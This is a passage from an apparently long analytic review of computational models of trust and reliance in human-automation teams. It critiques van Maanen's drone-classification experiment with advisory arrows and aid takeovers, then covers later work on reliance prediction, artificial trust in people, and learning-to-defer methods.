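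The ratio $\tau^+_i$ is positive trust in this source divided by average positive trust in all sources. The parameter $\beta_i$ sets how fast trust changes. The parameter $\eta_i$, which the researchers call autonomy, sets how much the operator judges a source on its own merits. After a bad result, negative trust grows by the same formula. After a neutral result, positive and negative trust both shrink at a rate set by the parameter $\gamma_i$.

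Suppose positive trust in a source is 0.4, $\eta$ is 0.5, and the source gives a right answer. If positive trust in each of two competitors is 0.2, the source is well above average, and positive trust in it grows at a rate of $0.36\beta$. If positive trust in each competitor is 0.7, the rate is only $0.26\beta$. At $\eta = 1$ the competitors make no difference. At $\eta = 0$ a right answer would even lower positive trust in a below-average source, which seems psychologically odd.

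Eighteen participants each did the task twice. A program searched for the parameter values that best reproduced each participant's choices in one session, then used them to predict that participant's choices in the other. The independent model predicted 72% of choices correctly and the relative model 80%, a significant difference (p < .01). The comparison excludes one participant's data, which an error had spoiled, and three of the remaining 34 pairs of scores, which the researchers removed as outliers.

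It's hard to judge how good 80% is because the researchers compared the models only with each other. A simple rule, such as predicting that the operator will choose the source he has chosen most often so far, might do nearly as well.

The independent model's 72% may also come from a faulty program. In the part of the program that the dissertation prints, the independent model adds the penalty to trust, whereas the formula adds one minus the penalty. The relative model uses the same penalties correctly. If the researchers ran the program as printed, the independent model predicted that people would rely on whichever source had done worst. It could still have scored 72% if the search settled on values of $\lambda$ near 1, because trust would then hardly change and the model would keep predicting the same source. If the program they ran had this error, the relative model's eight-point advantage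 is poor evidence that trust is relative.

The researchers also checked for patterns in the choices without using either model. When one source did better than all others at every step for at least five steps, every participant chose it at least once during that period or shortly afterwards. When a source was clearly better only on average, over at least six steps, 71% of participants did so. So people do respond to recent performance, but less dependably when the better source also makes mistakes. To test for relative trust, the researchers checked whether people chose a source at a different rate when its own results were the same but a competitor's differed. This test is less informative because any difference counted, including one due to chance.

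### The task

The experiment used a simulated military operation with two unmanned aircraft. Van Maanen, Wisse and colleagues (2011) presented it in a conference paper, *Effects of Reliance Support on Team Performance by Advising and Adaptive Autonomy*, and the dissertation gives a full account. Like the model test, the experiment had 18 participants. Their ages and computer habits were the same in both, so they were probably the same people.

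Participants worked in pairs at separate computers and were not allowed to talk. Each watched computer-generated video of the ground and classified 98 areas, two at a time, as places to attack, to help or to leave alone. They had to count what they saw and add up points:

| Object | Points |
|---|---|
| Tank | 2 |
| Rebel | 1 |
| Civilian | −1 |
| Car | −2 |

A total of 3 or more meant attack, −3 or less meant help, and anything in between meant leave alone. Two tanks and a civilian add up to 3, so the right answer is to attack.

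The two participants and a decision aid first each gave a classification. Each participant then saw all three classifications and indicated which he trusted most: his own, his partner's or the aid's. Finally, the correct answer appeared. The first two steps correspond to the prediction and the reliance decision in the button task, but with three sources to choose from.

Halfway through, the task became harder. The average number of objects in an area rose from 3 to 6.5, and the objects were partly transparent, so they blended into the background. The aid was right 80% of the time on average in the easy half and 70% in the hard half.

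Each participant worked under three conditions: without support for the reliance decision, with arrows that advised him whom to trust more or less, and with an aid that could make the decision itself. The order of the conditions varied between pairs. Each participant also did a separate run without support, which the researchers used to fit the trust models to him.

### Arrows and takeovers

For each source, the aid calculates what van Maanen calls the appropriateness of trust:

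$$\alpha_i(t) = \tau^d_i(t) - \tau^p_i(t)$$

The relative model gives the descriptive trust $\tau^d_i$, and a model like the 2007 one gives the prescriptive trust $\tau^p_i$. Both lie between 0 and 1. A positive $\alpha$ means that the operator trusts the source too much, and a negative $\alpha$ means that he trusts it too little.

In the arrow condition, an arrow appeared next to a source when its $\alpha$ was above 0.08 or below −0.08. An upward arrow advised the operator to rely on the source more, and a downward arrow to rely on it less. But the dissertation states that the arrow pointed up when $\alpha$ was above 0.08, which would tell an operator who already trusted a source too much to trust it even more. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, but if the program worked that way, the arrows gave the opposite of the intended advice.

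In the takeover condition, the aid added up the sizes of the three gaps, ignoring their signs, and set its own level of autonomy:

| Sum of the three gaps | Who makes the reliance decision |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.20 | The operator |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | The operator, if he confirms his choice with an extra keypress; otherwise the aid |
| Above 0.25 | The aid |

When the aid made the decision, it followed the source with the highest prescriptive trust. According to a footnote, choosing the level of autonomy can be seen as a metareliance decision, because it determines whether the operator's choice or the aid's takes effect.

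The drone aid makes this decision on a different basis from the 2007 rule, which let a choice stand if the agent who made it had a better record of choosing. The drone aid keeps no record of how its own choices or the operator's turn out. It assumes that prescriptive trust is correct and treats any large departure from it as the operator's error. It therefore treats an operator who distrusts it for a good reason, such as having noticed that it misses camouflaged tanks, the same as one who distrusts it for no reason.

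The thresholds also have little to do with mistakes. Van Maanen set the arrow threshold at 0.08 because that was the average gap in a pilot study, which ensured that arrows would appear. If 0.08 is typical for each of the three sources, the gaps add up to 0.24 on average, just short of the point at which the aid takes over. The aid could therefore take over the decision quite often even when the operator's calibration is ordinary.

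A more basic problem is that a large gap doesn't imply a bad choice. The operator's choice depends only on which source he trusts most, while $\alpha$ measures how far each trust value is from the warranted one. Here are two invented cases:

| | Himself | Partner | Aid | Most trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, operator's trust | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 | aid |
| Case A, warranted trust | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.78 | aid |
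| Case B, operator's trust | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.74 | himself |
| Case B, warranted trust | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.78 | aid |

In case A the gaps add up to 0.27, so the aid takes the decision from the operator and makes the same choice he would have made. In case B they add up to 0.08, so the operator keeps the decision, sees no arrows and follows the wrong source. The aid would get both cases right under a simpler rule, intervening only when the operator is about to follow a source other than the one with the highest prescriptive trust.

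The test of the trust models doesn't support this use of $\alpha$ either. The researchers scored the models on how well they predicted which source people chose, so only the order of the trust values mattered. A model that put all of an operator's trust values 0.1 too high would have predicted his choices equally well. But if his trust was in fact well calibrated, that error would have added 0.3 to the sum of the gaps, enough for a takeover on every trial.

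Like the 2007 estimates, $\alpha$ does not account for differences between cases. An operator could have perfectly calibrated trust in the aid and still follow it on exactly the areas where its advice is wrong. His reliance would then not meet the definition of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis use, which requires telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference.

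The published formulas update descriptive trust using the sources' results, but not the operator's latest choices or the arrows. If an arrow persuaded the operator to trust his partner less, the estimate of his trust would not reflect this, and the arrow might stay on the screen after he had followed its advice.

### The results

The team score was 1 minus the average penalty. The penalty was one point for attacking an area that needed help, helping an area that should have been attacked, or giving no answer. It was half a point for confusing either action with "leave alone".

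| Condition | Team score | Standard deviation | Difference from no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.8721 | 0.0679 | |
| Arrows | 0.8941 | 0.0450 | +0.0220 |
| Takeovers | 0.8695 | 0.0534 | −0.0026 |

The differences between the three conditions were not significant (p = .15). The arrow condition's lead equals about four fewer half-point mistakes over 98 areas. Scores were slightly lower in the takeover condition than with no support, although the dissertation states that scores were somewhat higher in both support conditions. The abstract of the conference paper by van Maanen and colleagues reports "promising results".

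The experiment was too small to measure effects of this size precisely. The test's degrees of freedom, 2 and 24, imply that it covered 13 of the 18 participants, and the dissertation doesn't account for the other five. Based on the published figures, each difference has a margin of error of about ±0.028, so the arrows could have helped by as much as 0.05 or done slight harm, and the takeovers could have helped or harmed by about 0.025. The 2007 rule's lead of about four right answers per hundred would equal 0.02 to 0.04 on this scale, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size.

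Participants preferred the arrows to the takeovers. On a scale from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("fantastic"), the median rating was 3 for the arrows and 2 for the takeovers (p = .02). Van Maanen had expected this because people dislike giving up control over an outcome they feel responsible for, and other studies have found similar resistance. We can't tell from the ratings whether participants objected to losing the decision itself or to losing it for no visible reason, though an operator in case A would have had good reason to be annoyed.

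### Did weaker operators gain more?

Van Maanen reports one strongly significant benefit, that support helped the less competent participants more. He measured competence as a participant's score without support, and gain as the score with support minus the score without it. Competence had a standardised regression weight of −.76 for the gain from arrows (p = .002) and −.74 for the gain from takeovers (p = .003).

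These figures don't establish the benefit, because the score without support is used to measure both competence and gain. A participant who happens to have a bad run without support gets a low competence score and a large gain. This produces a negative relation between competence and gain even if support has no effect.

We can work out how strong that relation would be. Let $X$ be the score without support and $Y$ the score with it, with standard deviations $s_X$ and $s_Y$. If the two scores have nothing to do with each other, the correlation between the gain and the competence measure is

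$$\text{corr}(Y - X,\; X) = \frac{-s_X}{\sqrt{s_X^2 + s_Y^2}}$$

With a single predictor, the standardised weight equals this correlation. The published standard deviations give −.83 for arrows and −.79 for takeovers. The reported weights are slightly weaker than unrelated scores would produce.

The weights could hardly have come out otherwise. When scores vary less with support than without it, as they did here, the correlation can't be closer to zero than $-\sqrt{1 - s_Y^2/s_X^2}$, however the two scores are related. That limit is −.75 for arrows and −.62 for takeovers. Testing these weights against zero therefore provides very little evidence about whom the support helped.

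The standard deviation of scores fell from 0.068 without support to 0.045 with arrows, so the arrows may have helped weaker participants more than stronger ones. With 13 people, though, a drop of that size could well be due to chance.

The researchers could have tested this better by measuring competence on the extra run that each participant did without support, and using the three main scores only to measure the gain. One of their own comparisons also avoids the problem, because the difference between a participant's scores with takeovers and with arrows doesn't include the score without support. Competence did not predict that difference (β = −.13, p = .65).

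The team also expected support to help more in the hard half of the task, when operators have less attention for judging their sources. They found no evidence of this (p = .52).

### Why the takeovers gained nothing

The most informative result, reported in a footnote, is that the operators' reliance decisions did not differ significantly from those the aid would have made. The paper omits the figures "for reasons of brevity". If the aid chose no better than the operators, there was no reason to expect that giving it more decisions would raise the score, however well it estimated their trust.

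Operators predicted much worse than the aid in the button task, but in the drone task they did about as well as the aid would have done alone, or better. The aid was right about 75% of the time over the whole drone task, so its own classifications would have scored between 0.75 and 0.875, depending on how serious its mistakes were. Operators scored 0.872 with no support for their choices. Van Maanen suggests that choosing whom to rely on may have been too easy.

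The takeover rule also followed the single most trusted source even when the operator could see that the other two agreed on a different answer. If each of the three is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them are right 84% of the time, so siding with the majority would be better than following any one source. The real advantage would have been smaller, because both participants watched the same footage and probably struggled with the same areas. Still, operators who noticed when two answers matched had information that estimates of trust in single sources couldn't provide.

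Van Maanen offers other explanations too. The trust estimates may have been too inaccurate to trigger the right interventions, participants may have had to divide their attention between the arrows and the video, and those who disliked the takeovers may have put in less effort. He recommends improving the trust models. That seems worthwhile only if the aid's choices improve as well, since even with a perfect estimate of the operator's trust, an aid that chose no better than the operator would still take over.

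### Later models of human reliance

Researchers have since built more detailed models of how people come to rely on automation. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, in *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*, found that most computational trust models had been validated by reproducing experimental results, with relatively few attempts to use them in a working system. They also argue that a model that estimates trust without accurately predicting reliance is of limited use to designers, because the end goal is good performance by the person and the machine.

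*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) deals directly with predicting reliance. In its experiment, 245 people judged from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person judged 20 cases with advice from an AI model that was right in 15 of them. One group lost more points for a mistake than they earned for a right answer, and the other group lost fewer.

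Their hidden Markov model assumes that a person is always in one of three states of trust: low, medium or high. It has three parts:

- The person's background and the first case determine the probability of each starting state.
- The current case and the outcome of the previous one determine the probability of moving to another state.
- The state, the case and the previous outcome together determine the probability of accepting the advice.

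Unlike the drone aid, this model uses a person's choices to infer their current state. It also uses the features of each case, so the same level of trust can lead to different decisions. It predicted individual decisions better than several standard machine-learning methods, a model in which people weigh possible gains against possible losses, and an earlier model with fixed equations for trust. The previous outcome was more useful for prediction than the features of the case. People's trust was also more stable when mistakes had serious consequences.

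Li and colleagues trained the model on four fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest, so the predictions were for new people. They did not use the model to intervene. They caution that it may not carry over to settings where people don't learn right away whether the AI was correct.

Hussein and colleagues review other systems that respond to the operator's trust during the task. One changed how an unmanned aircraft flew when the operator's estimated trust dropped, and this significantly improved performance over a version that didn't adapt. They note that most such systems respond to lost trust and few to excessive trust.

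In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) addressed excessive trust in another drone task, without using a psychological model. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and could either look for potholes themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time until a storm broke, and 50% of the time afterwards. If a participant kept choosing automatic inspection when manual inspection had become better, the system inferred over-trust and showed a warning. It didn't have to estimate which was better, because the researchers had built that into the experiment.

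The screen showed an indicator of the drone's reliability throughout, but participants who got no warnings hardly responded to the drop, inspecting manually 15% of the time in good weather and 22% in the storm. Among those who saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea", manual inspection rose from 17% to 63%. When they inspected manually in the storm, they also distinguished roads with potholes from roads without them more reliably than participants who got no warnings.

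Accuracy in the storm was 72% with the written message and 60% with no warning, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups, three of which got other kinds of warning. I would not read much into the lack of significance, because the change in choices accounts for the gap almost exactly. Manual inspection was right about 86% of the time in the storm, so the two rates of manual choice should give accuracies of about 73% and 58%. With only six checkpoints per person in that comparison, a real gain of this size could easily fall short of significance. I am more concerned that the results exclude 78 of the 194 people who started the experiment, because they steered the drone off course and ran out of time.

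*Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) contains the closest successor to the drone aid's $\alpha$. For each image of distorted text, participants could type the text themselves or hand the image to an AI. A neural network trained on the choices of 151 people predicted from a person's history whether they would hand over the next image, and it was right 81.6% of the time.

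For each image, the system predicts the probability $r$ that the person will hand it to the AI, both if he sees the AI's confidence and if he doesn't. It uses the gap $|r - p|$ between each prediction and the AI's estimated chance of success, $p$, to decide whether to show the confidence. This improves on $\alpha$ because the gap is specific to the current image and the system predicts the effect of its intervention before making it.

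Fukuchi and Yamada used this live with 52 new participants. With the system choosing when to show the AI's confidence, people's decisions stayed about as good even when they saw it less often. In the comparison group, where the timing was random, decisions got worse as the information became rarer.

A small gap between $r$ and $p$ is still an odd target, because it ignores how good the person is, which the 2007 aid tracked. If the AI has a 70% chance of reading an image correctly, the gap is zero when the person hands over 70% of such images. But someone who would read half of them correctly should hand over all of them, and someone who would read 90% correctly should hand over none.

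The largest reported gains come from the system in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), which asked people to rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after every case instead of inferring it. The participants were laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, and they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

Doctors' reported trust in the AI was strongly related to whether they then accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The system therefore showed reasons for the AI's answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. In the most favourable case, this cut inappropriate reliance by 38% and improved the accuracy of decisions by 20%. Short forced pauses also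 reduced over-reliance, but not under-reliance.

Srinivasan and Thomason then dropped the question and tried to estimate trust from the interaction alone, as the drone aid had to. None of their methods, whether simple rules or trained models, identified moments of high and low trust accurately enough. This makes van Maanen's suspicion about his own estimates more plausible, though the tasks are too different for this result to confirm it.

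More detailed records of behaviour might help. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) grouped people's mouse movements, clicks and switches between pages while they did tasks with a chatbot. Some patterns were associated with higher overreliance, such as pausing before writing a prompt, or going back and forth between the chatbot and the task with a single scroll and a click each time. An aid could collect such signals without interrupting the operator, whereas asking a question after every case seems much less practical when the operator has two video feeds to watch.

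## Estimates that vary by task, person and case

The 2007 aid kept one success rate for each agent's predictions, however hard the trial was. In later robotics models, a machine's trust in a person depends on how demanding the task is and whether the person is willing to do it. Later machine-learning models estimate how likely a person is to be right on each case.

### Trust that depends on the task

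Roboticists call a machine's trust in another agent *artificial trust* and the kind people have *natural trust*. Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues (2021) proposed one model for both in *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*. In the model, a person and a robot divide a series of different tasks between them, so the robot needs an estimate of the person's chance of succeeding at each one.

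Every task in the model requires a certain level, between 0 and 1, of each relevant capability. Every agent has an actual level of each capability on the same scale and tends to succeed when it meets all the requirements. The robot doesn't know the person's level. It keeps a lower bound $\ell$ and an upper bound $u$, and treats every level between them as equally likely. Its trust in the person, for a task that requires level $\bar\lambda$, is the probability that his level is at least that high:

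$$\text{trust} = \frac{u - \bar\lambda}{u - \ell} \quad \text{for } \ell < \bar\lambda < u$$

Trust is 1 for tasks below the range and 0 for tasks above it. If a task requires several capabilities, the robot multiplies the trust values for each capability.

The bounds start at 0 and 1. When the person succeeds at a task inside the range, the lower bound moves up to that task's requirement, and when he fails at one, the upper bound moves down to it. A surprise widens the range again: if he fails at a task below the range, the lower bound drops to that level, and if he succeeds at one above it, the upper bound rises. Here is an example with one capability:

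| What the person does | Range afterwards | Trust for a task at 0.4 | Trust for a task at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Succeeds at 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Fails at 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Fails at 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The robot has estimates for tasks at 0.4 and 0.6, even though it has never seen this person attempt either. The 2007 tally can't produce such estimates because it has no information about how tasks differ.

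The update rule is crude, though. A single success at 0.5 brings trust to 1 for every easier task, even if the person was lucky. In the button task, where every trial is equally demanding, one success and one failure would reduce the range to a single point, and no later result would change it. The rule also ignores which capability probably caused a failure. If a newcomer fails at a task that requires 0.2 in sensing and 0.9 in processing, the rule lowers both upper bounds. The robot then estimates the person's sensing at 0.2 or less, although the processing requirement is the more likely reason for the failure.

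Azevedo-Sa and colleagues offer an alternative for robots with a longer record of the person's results. The robot computes the person's success rate on each kind of task, then picks the bounds whose predicted trust best fits all of those rates together. This method is much less affected by luck and can use successes on other tasks to work out which capability the person lacked. Someone still has to rate what each task requires, which the researchers acknowledge is a drawback.

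Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested their model of natural trust on 284 people recruited online. Participants rated how much sensing and processing each of four driving tasks would demand of an automated vehicle. They then watched short videos in which the vehicle succeeded or failed at three of the tasks, and after each video they rated their trust in it for the fourth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions of these trust ratings were off by 0.196 on average, compared with 0.220 for a model that estimated how similar the tasks were from their descriptions and 0.280 for one designed for a single task.

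So task requirements help predict how far people trust a machine. The researchers used only a simulation to test whether a robot can judge people this way. In it, an invented agent with two fixed capabilities attempted randomly chosen tasks and usually succeeded when it met both requirements. The robot's estimates became more accurate as the agent attempted more tasks. This confirms that the method works on an agent that behaves as the model assumes, but real people may not behave that way.

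### Whether a person can do a task, and whether he will

The operator in the button task answered on every trial because the experiment required it. People who can choose their tasks may not do a task even if they can. In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) therefore split a machine's trust in a person into two beliefs: that the person can do the task, and that the person will do it. They took three underlying traits from a standard model of trust in organisations: ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the one who trusts) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). A machine can't observe these traits, so the researchers looked for behaviour that might reveal them.

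In one experiment, 54 people each spent ten minutes collecting products in a simulated supermarket. Two simple programs, Agent X and Agent Z, each asked for a product. Participants chose which agent to help, searched the aisles and brought the product back. They could also give up, or press "Collected" without having the product, which counted as a lie. A lie earned the participant the same 10 personal points as a real delivery but reduced the team's score by 5.

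To get a wider range of behaviour, the researchers let one group see every product from anywhere in the shop. They asked a second group to imagine that Agent X was a friend, and a third to imagine that their pay depended on their personal score. A fourth group got no advantage or story. Afterwards, all participants rated their own ability, benevolence and integrity during the task.

| Trait | Observable cue | Correlation with self-rating |
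|---|---|---|
| Ability | Time per delivered product | −0.2 |
| Ability | Steps per product, relative to the shortest route | 0.0 |
| Benevolence towards X | Share of deliveries that went to X | 0.3 |
| Integrity | Honesty about deliveries | 0.1 |

Only the benevolence cue was clearly related to the self-ratings, and the relation was weak. The study barely tested the integrity cues because hardly anyone lied or gave up, even in the group that had a reason to.

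Centeio Jorge and colleagues also compared the cues with what participants achieved for Agent X and found three high correlations. The share of deliveries that went to X correlated at 0.8 with the share of X's requests that the participant fulfilled. The number of deliveries to X correlated at −0.7 with time per product and at 0.7 with how fast the participant moved. The researchers note that these correlations are to be expected from how the measures are defined. The two shares are almost the same quantity. Each time a participant helped Z, X counted that as a refusal and asked for something else. If nobody lies or gives up, X makes about one request for every delivery to either agent, so both shares have nearly the same numerator and denominator.

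The participants' accounts of their goals are more useful. Of the 50 people who answered the question about goals, 39 said they wanted to collect as many products as possible, and 34 said they wanted to do it as fast as possible. About half chose products that looked easy to find or were close by. Only two set out to help Agent X in particular. Some participants said they didn't see the agents as teammates at all.

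An agent that only counted refusals would misjudge these people. If X happened to ask for products at the far end of the shop, it would record many refusals and could rate the participant as unwilling to help, when he only wanted a shorter walk. To avoid this, the agent would have to include the effort each task takes in its estimate, much as Azevedo-Sa and colleagues include the task's difficulty.

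In a later dissertation, *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge (2026) similarly concludes that people often choose tasks by weighing rewards against effort and time. Because willingness is hard to infer from behaviour, Centeio Jorge suggests asking people directly how competent and willing they are. In one of the dissertation's studies, people wanted artificial teammates to consider their preferences, but only when the situation wasn't critical. In urgent work, they cared most about efficiency.

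Designers must also decide what a machine should do with such an estimate. In *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that takes over the tasks its human teammate likes least. They propose to test three versions in a simulated rescue mission, one that ignores preferences, one that uses them, and one that also explains the resulting division of work in advance. They point out that designers must first set how low trust has to fall before the machine steps in, and choose whether to aim for performance, low risk or a satisfied teammate, since these can conflict.

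Language models judge people without an explicit formula for trust. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) examines the trust implied by a model's output in decisions about a person, and whether that trust responds to signs of the person's competence or benevolence. An aid built on such a model could rate an operator from a description, before it had any record of the operator's answers, but its designers would have to check those ratings against results.

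### Few tests with people

*Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 papers from 2013 to 2023 that proposed a mathematical model of trust and tested it in some way. Fifty of the papers model a machine's trust in others, and 40 of those concern trust in people. In 17 of the 40, the machine's trust depends on how well the person performs the task, as in the 2007 models. A few use predictions of the person's capability or behaviour instead.

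Of the 101 papers, 55 report only simulations, 30 used physical robots, eight report studies in which people watched videos or used a simulated system, and eight combined settings. These counts include models of people's trust in robots, so they don't show how many of the 40 models of trust in people assessed real people. Some studies with physical robots may also have had no human participants, because some of the papers are about robots that assess other robots.

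Comparisons between models are rarer still. Vinanzi and colleagues found that most researchers compare their own system with and without trust, and that only two of the papers test a model against other published methods. They call for shared benchmarks and more experiments outside the laboratory. So far, there is much more evidence that engineers can model trust in people than that these models improve a machine's decisions.

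### When to pass a case on

Research on *learning to defer* starts from the decision. A model sees a case and either answers it or passes it to a person. Whether it should pass the case on depends on two numbers. Let $x$ be everything the model can see of the case, $m(x)$ the chance that the model's answer is right, and $h(x)$ the chance that the person's answer would be right. If the model passes on a fraction $s$ of such cases, the share of right answers among them is

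$$(1-s)\,m(x) + s\,h(x) = m(x) + s\,\big(h(x) - m(x)\big)$$

When $h(x)$ is larger than $m(x)$, this grows with $s$, so the model should pass all such cases to the person. When $h(x)$ is smaller, the model should keep them all. If taking the person's time counts as a loss of $c$, in the same units as accuracy, the model should pass a case on only when $h(x) - c$ exceeds $m(x)$.

With no cost, accuracy over all cases is the average of $\max(m(x), h(x))$. Subtracting the better agent's overall accuracy gives the gain $G_Z$ from Shihab and colleagues' work on routers, with $x$ as the signal. The 2007 reliance rule also compares the two agents, but only by their overall accuracy.

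Take a model and a person who sort images into three categories:

| Kind of image | Share of images | Model right | Person right | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 95% | 85% | Model |
| Blurred | 25% | 60% | 80% | Person |
| Faint | 25% | 50% | 35% | Model |

The model alone is right on 75% of images and the person on about 71%. Under the deferral rule they reach 80%.

The faint images show why the model's own confidence isn't enough to decide which cases to pass to the person. The model is bad at these images, but the person is even worse. A common policy is to pass the person every case in which the model's confidence is below some threshold. With a threshold of 70%, the person would get the faint images as well as the blurred ones, and accuracy would be only 76%.

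### Training a model to defer

In practice nobody supplies $m(x)$ and $h(x)$, so a model has to learn them, or learn the decision directly, from past cases with known answers and a record of what the person said. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, train the model and its deferral decision together. For each past case, the quantity to minimise is

$$(1-s)\times\text{model's loss} + s\times\text{person's loss}$$

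where a loss measures how wrong an answer was, and $s$ is now the probability that the model defers. A probability is easier to train than a yes-or-no decision because small changes in it produce small changes in the loss.

On the blurred images, if each error counts as 1, the model's average loss is 0.40 and the person's is 0.20. With a deferral probability of $s$, the total loss is $0.40 - 0.20s$, so training raises $s$. On the faint images, the model's average loss is 0.50 and the person's is 0.65. The total is then $0.50 + 0.15s$, so training lowers $s$.

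The formula also lets training focus the model's limited capacity on the cases it will keep, because the model's own errors hardly count where $s$ is close to 1. The model may become worse at blurred images and better at faint ones, which is worthwhile if someone else handles the blurred ones. A system that first trains the best possible model and only then decides what to pass on doesn't get this benefit. Madras and colleagues tested their method with simulated decision-makers instead of people.

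Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat deferral as one more category. For the images, their model would divide a total score of 1 among the three categories and a fourth option, "defer". If $q$ stands for these scores, the loss on a past case is

$$-\ln q_{\text{correct category}} \;-\; [\text{person was right}]\,\ln q_{\text{defer}}$$

The bracket is 1 if the person got that case right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the model for a high score on the correct category. The second rewards it for a high score on deferral, but only if the person got the case right.

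To see why this leads to the deferral rule, average the loss over all cases that look like $x$. Each category's logarithm gets a weight equal to that category's probability, and the logarithm for deferral gets the weight $h(x)$. A sum of this kind is smallest when the scores are proportional to the weights. The category probabilities add up to 1, so the weights add up to $1 + h(x)$, and the best scores are

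$$q_k = \frac{P(\text{category } k \mid x)}{1 + h(x)}, \qquad q_{\text{defer}} = \frac{h(x)}{1 + h(x)}$$

The model picks the option with the highest score. Deferral wins exactly when $h(x)$ is larger than the probability of the most likely category, which is $m(x)$. For the three kinds of image, the scores come out like this:

| Kind of image | Score of the most likely category | Score of "defer" | Result |
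|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 / 1.85 = 0.51 | 0.85 / 1.85 = 0.46 | Answer |
| Blurred | 0.60 / 1.80 = 0.33 | 0.80 / 1.80 = 0.44 | Defer |
| Faint | 0.50 / 1.35 = 0.37 | 0.35 / 1.35 = 0.26 | Answer |

"Consistent" in the title means that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the loss produces the best deferral decisions. This is not guaranteed with limited data.

The main constraint is usually the amount of data about people. Suppose the person has labelled 60 of these images, of which 15 are blurred. His true accuracy on blurred images is 80%, but an estimate from 15 answers will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, which is half of his lead over the model. This also assumes that someone has already sorted the images into the right three kinds, which a deferral model has to learn to do itself.

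A change of operator also causes problems, because $h(x)$ describes one individual. If a colleague who is right on only 55% of blurred images took over, the trained model would keep passing those images on, and accuracy would fall to about 74%, slightly worse than if the model had answered everything itself. The 2007 aid avoids this by starting a new record for each operator, but it learns only an average.

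### Estimating a person's chances from 20 answers

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, found a way to estimate a person's chance of being right on each case, called the *correctness likelihood*, from very few answers. The task was to judge from five facts, such as age, occupation and working hours, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was a simple statistical model whose confidence scores matched its accuracy well.

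The estimate of the person's chances takes four steps:

1. The person judges 20 cases alone.
2. A program fits a decision tree to these answers and turns it into if-then rules that imitate the person.
3. The person reads the rules and corrects them where they don't describe how he decides.
4. For each new case, the program finds the ten most similar cases in a large set with known incomes, applies the rules to predict what the person would have said about them, and counts how often he would have been right.

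The fourth step makes up for the shortage of data. The person never sees the ten similar cases, because the program needs only a prediction of his answers to compare with the known incomes.

Similar cases count for more if they are closer to the new one. A case at distance $d$ gets the weight $w = 2/(2+d)$, and the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\Big[w_i \times (\text{1 if right, 0 if wrong}) + (1-w_i)\times 0.5\Big]$$

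so distant cases pull it towards 50%, the result of guessing. If all ten cases are at distance 1 and the person would get eight of them right, the estimate is 70%, not 80%. The researchers then compare this figure with the AI's confidence, which has no such pull. When there are no close matches, the comparison therefore tends to underrate a person who is better than chance.

Ma and colleagues checked the method on 30 people who judged another 20 cases without help. The rules predicted 80.7% of their answers. Without the correction made in the third step, the rules predicted 77.5%, so that step may add too little to justify the extra work. People's average estimated chance of being right correlated with their actual accuracy at 0.48. In the cases where only the person or only the AI was right, choosing whichever had the higher estimate gave the right answer 76.4% of the time. A rule that chose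 the AI whenever its confidence was above 70%, and the person otherwise, gave the right answer 66.7% of the time.

### Telling people who is more likely to be right

The main experiment had 293 participants, 289 of whom gave valid responses. Each judged 20 cases alone, corrected the rules, and then judged 20 more in one of five ways:

- **Alone**, with no AI.
- **AI confidence**: they saw the AI's answer and how confident it was.
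- **Direct display**: they saw the AI's answer and both estimated chances, with a sentence saying who was more likely to be right.
- **Adaptive workflow**: if the person had the higher estimate, he had to answer before he could see the AI's answer. Otherwise he saw it immediately.
- **Adaptive recommendation**: they always saw an explanation of the AI's reasoning, but the AI's answer itself was hidden from anyone with the higher estimate.

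The AI alone was right on 70% of the cases.

| Condition | Right answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 72.1% | 11.3 |
| AI confidence | 72.0% | 9.9 |
| Direct display | 75.8% | 7.8 |
| Adaptive workflow | 76.7% | 8.5 |
| Adaptive recommendation | 75.4% | 7.2 |

Seeing the AI's confidence didn't help people on average. All three groups that used the estimates did better than both the AI alone and the people who worked alone, a result called complementarity. Only the adaptive workflow was significantly better than the AI-confidence group (p = .027); the differences for the other two were not significant (p = .078 for both). The adaptive workflow's gain was about one extra right answer in 20.

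Most of the improvement came from cases in which the AI was wrong. People who saw only its confidence accepted more of its wrong answers than people in the other conditions with an AI. When the AI was right, the AI-confidence group did not differ significantly from the three new conditions. However, hiding the AI's answer hurt performance when the person had the higher estimate but the AI was right. In those cases, the adaptive-recommendation group did worse than the other two groups that used the estimates.

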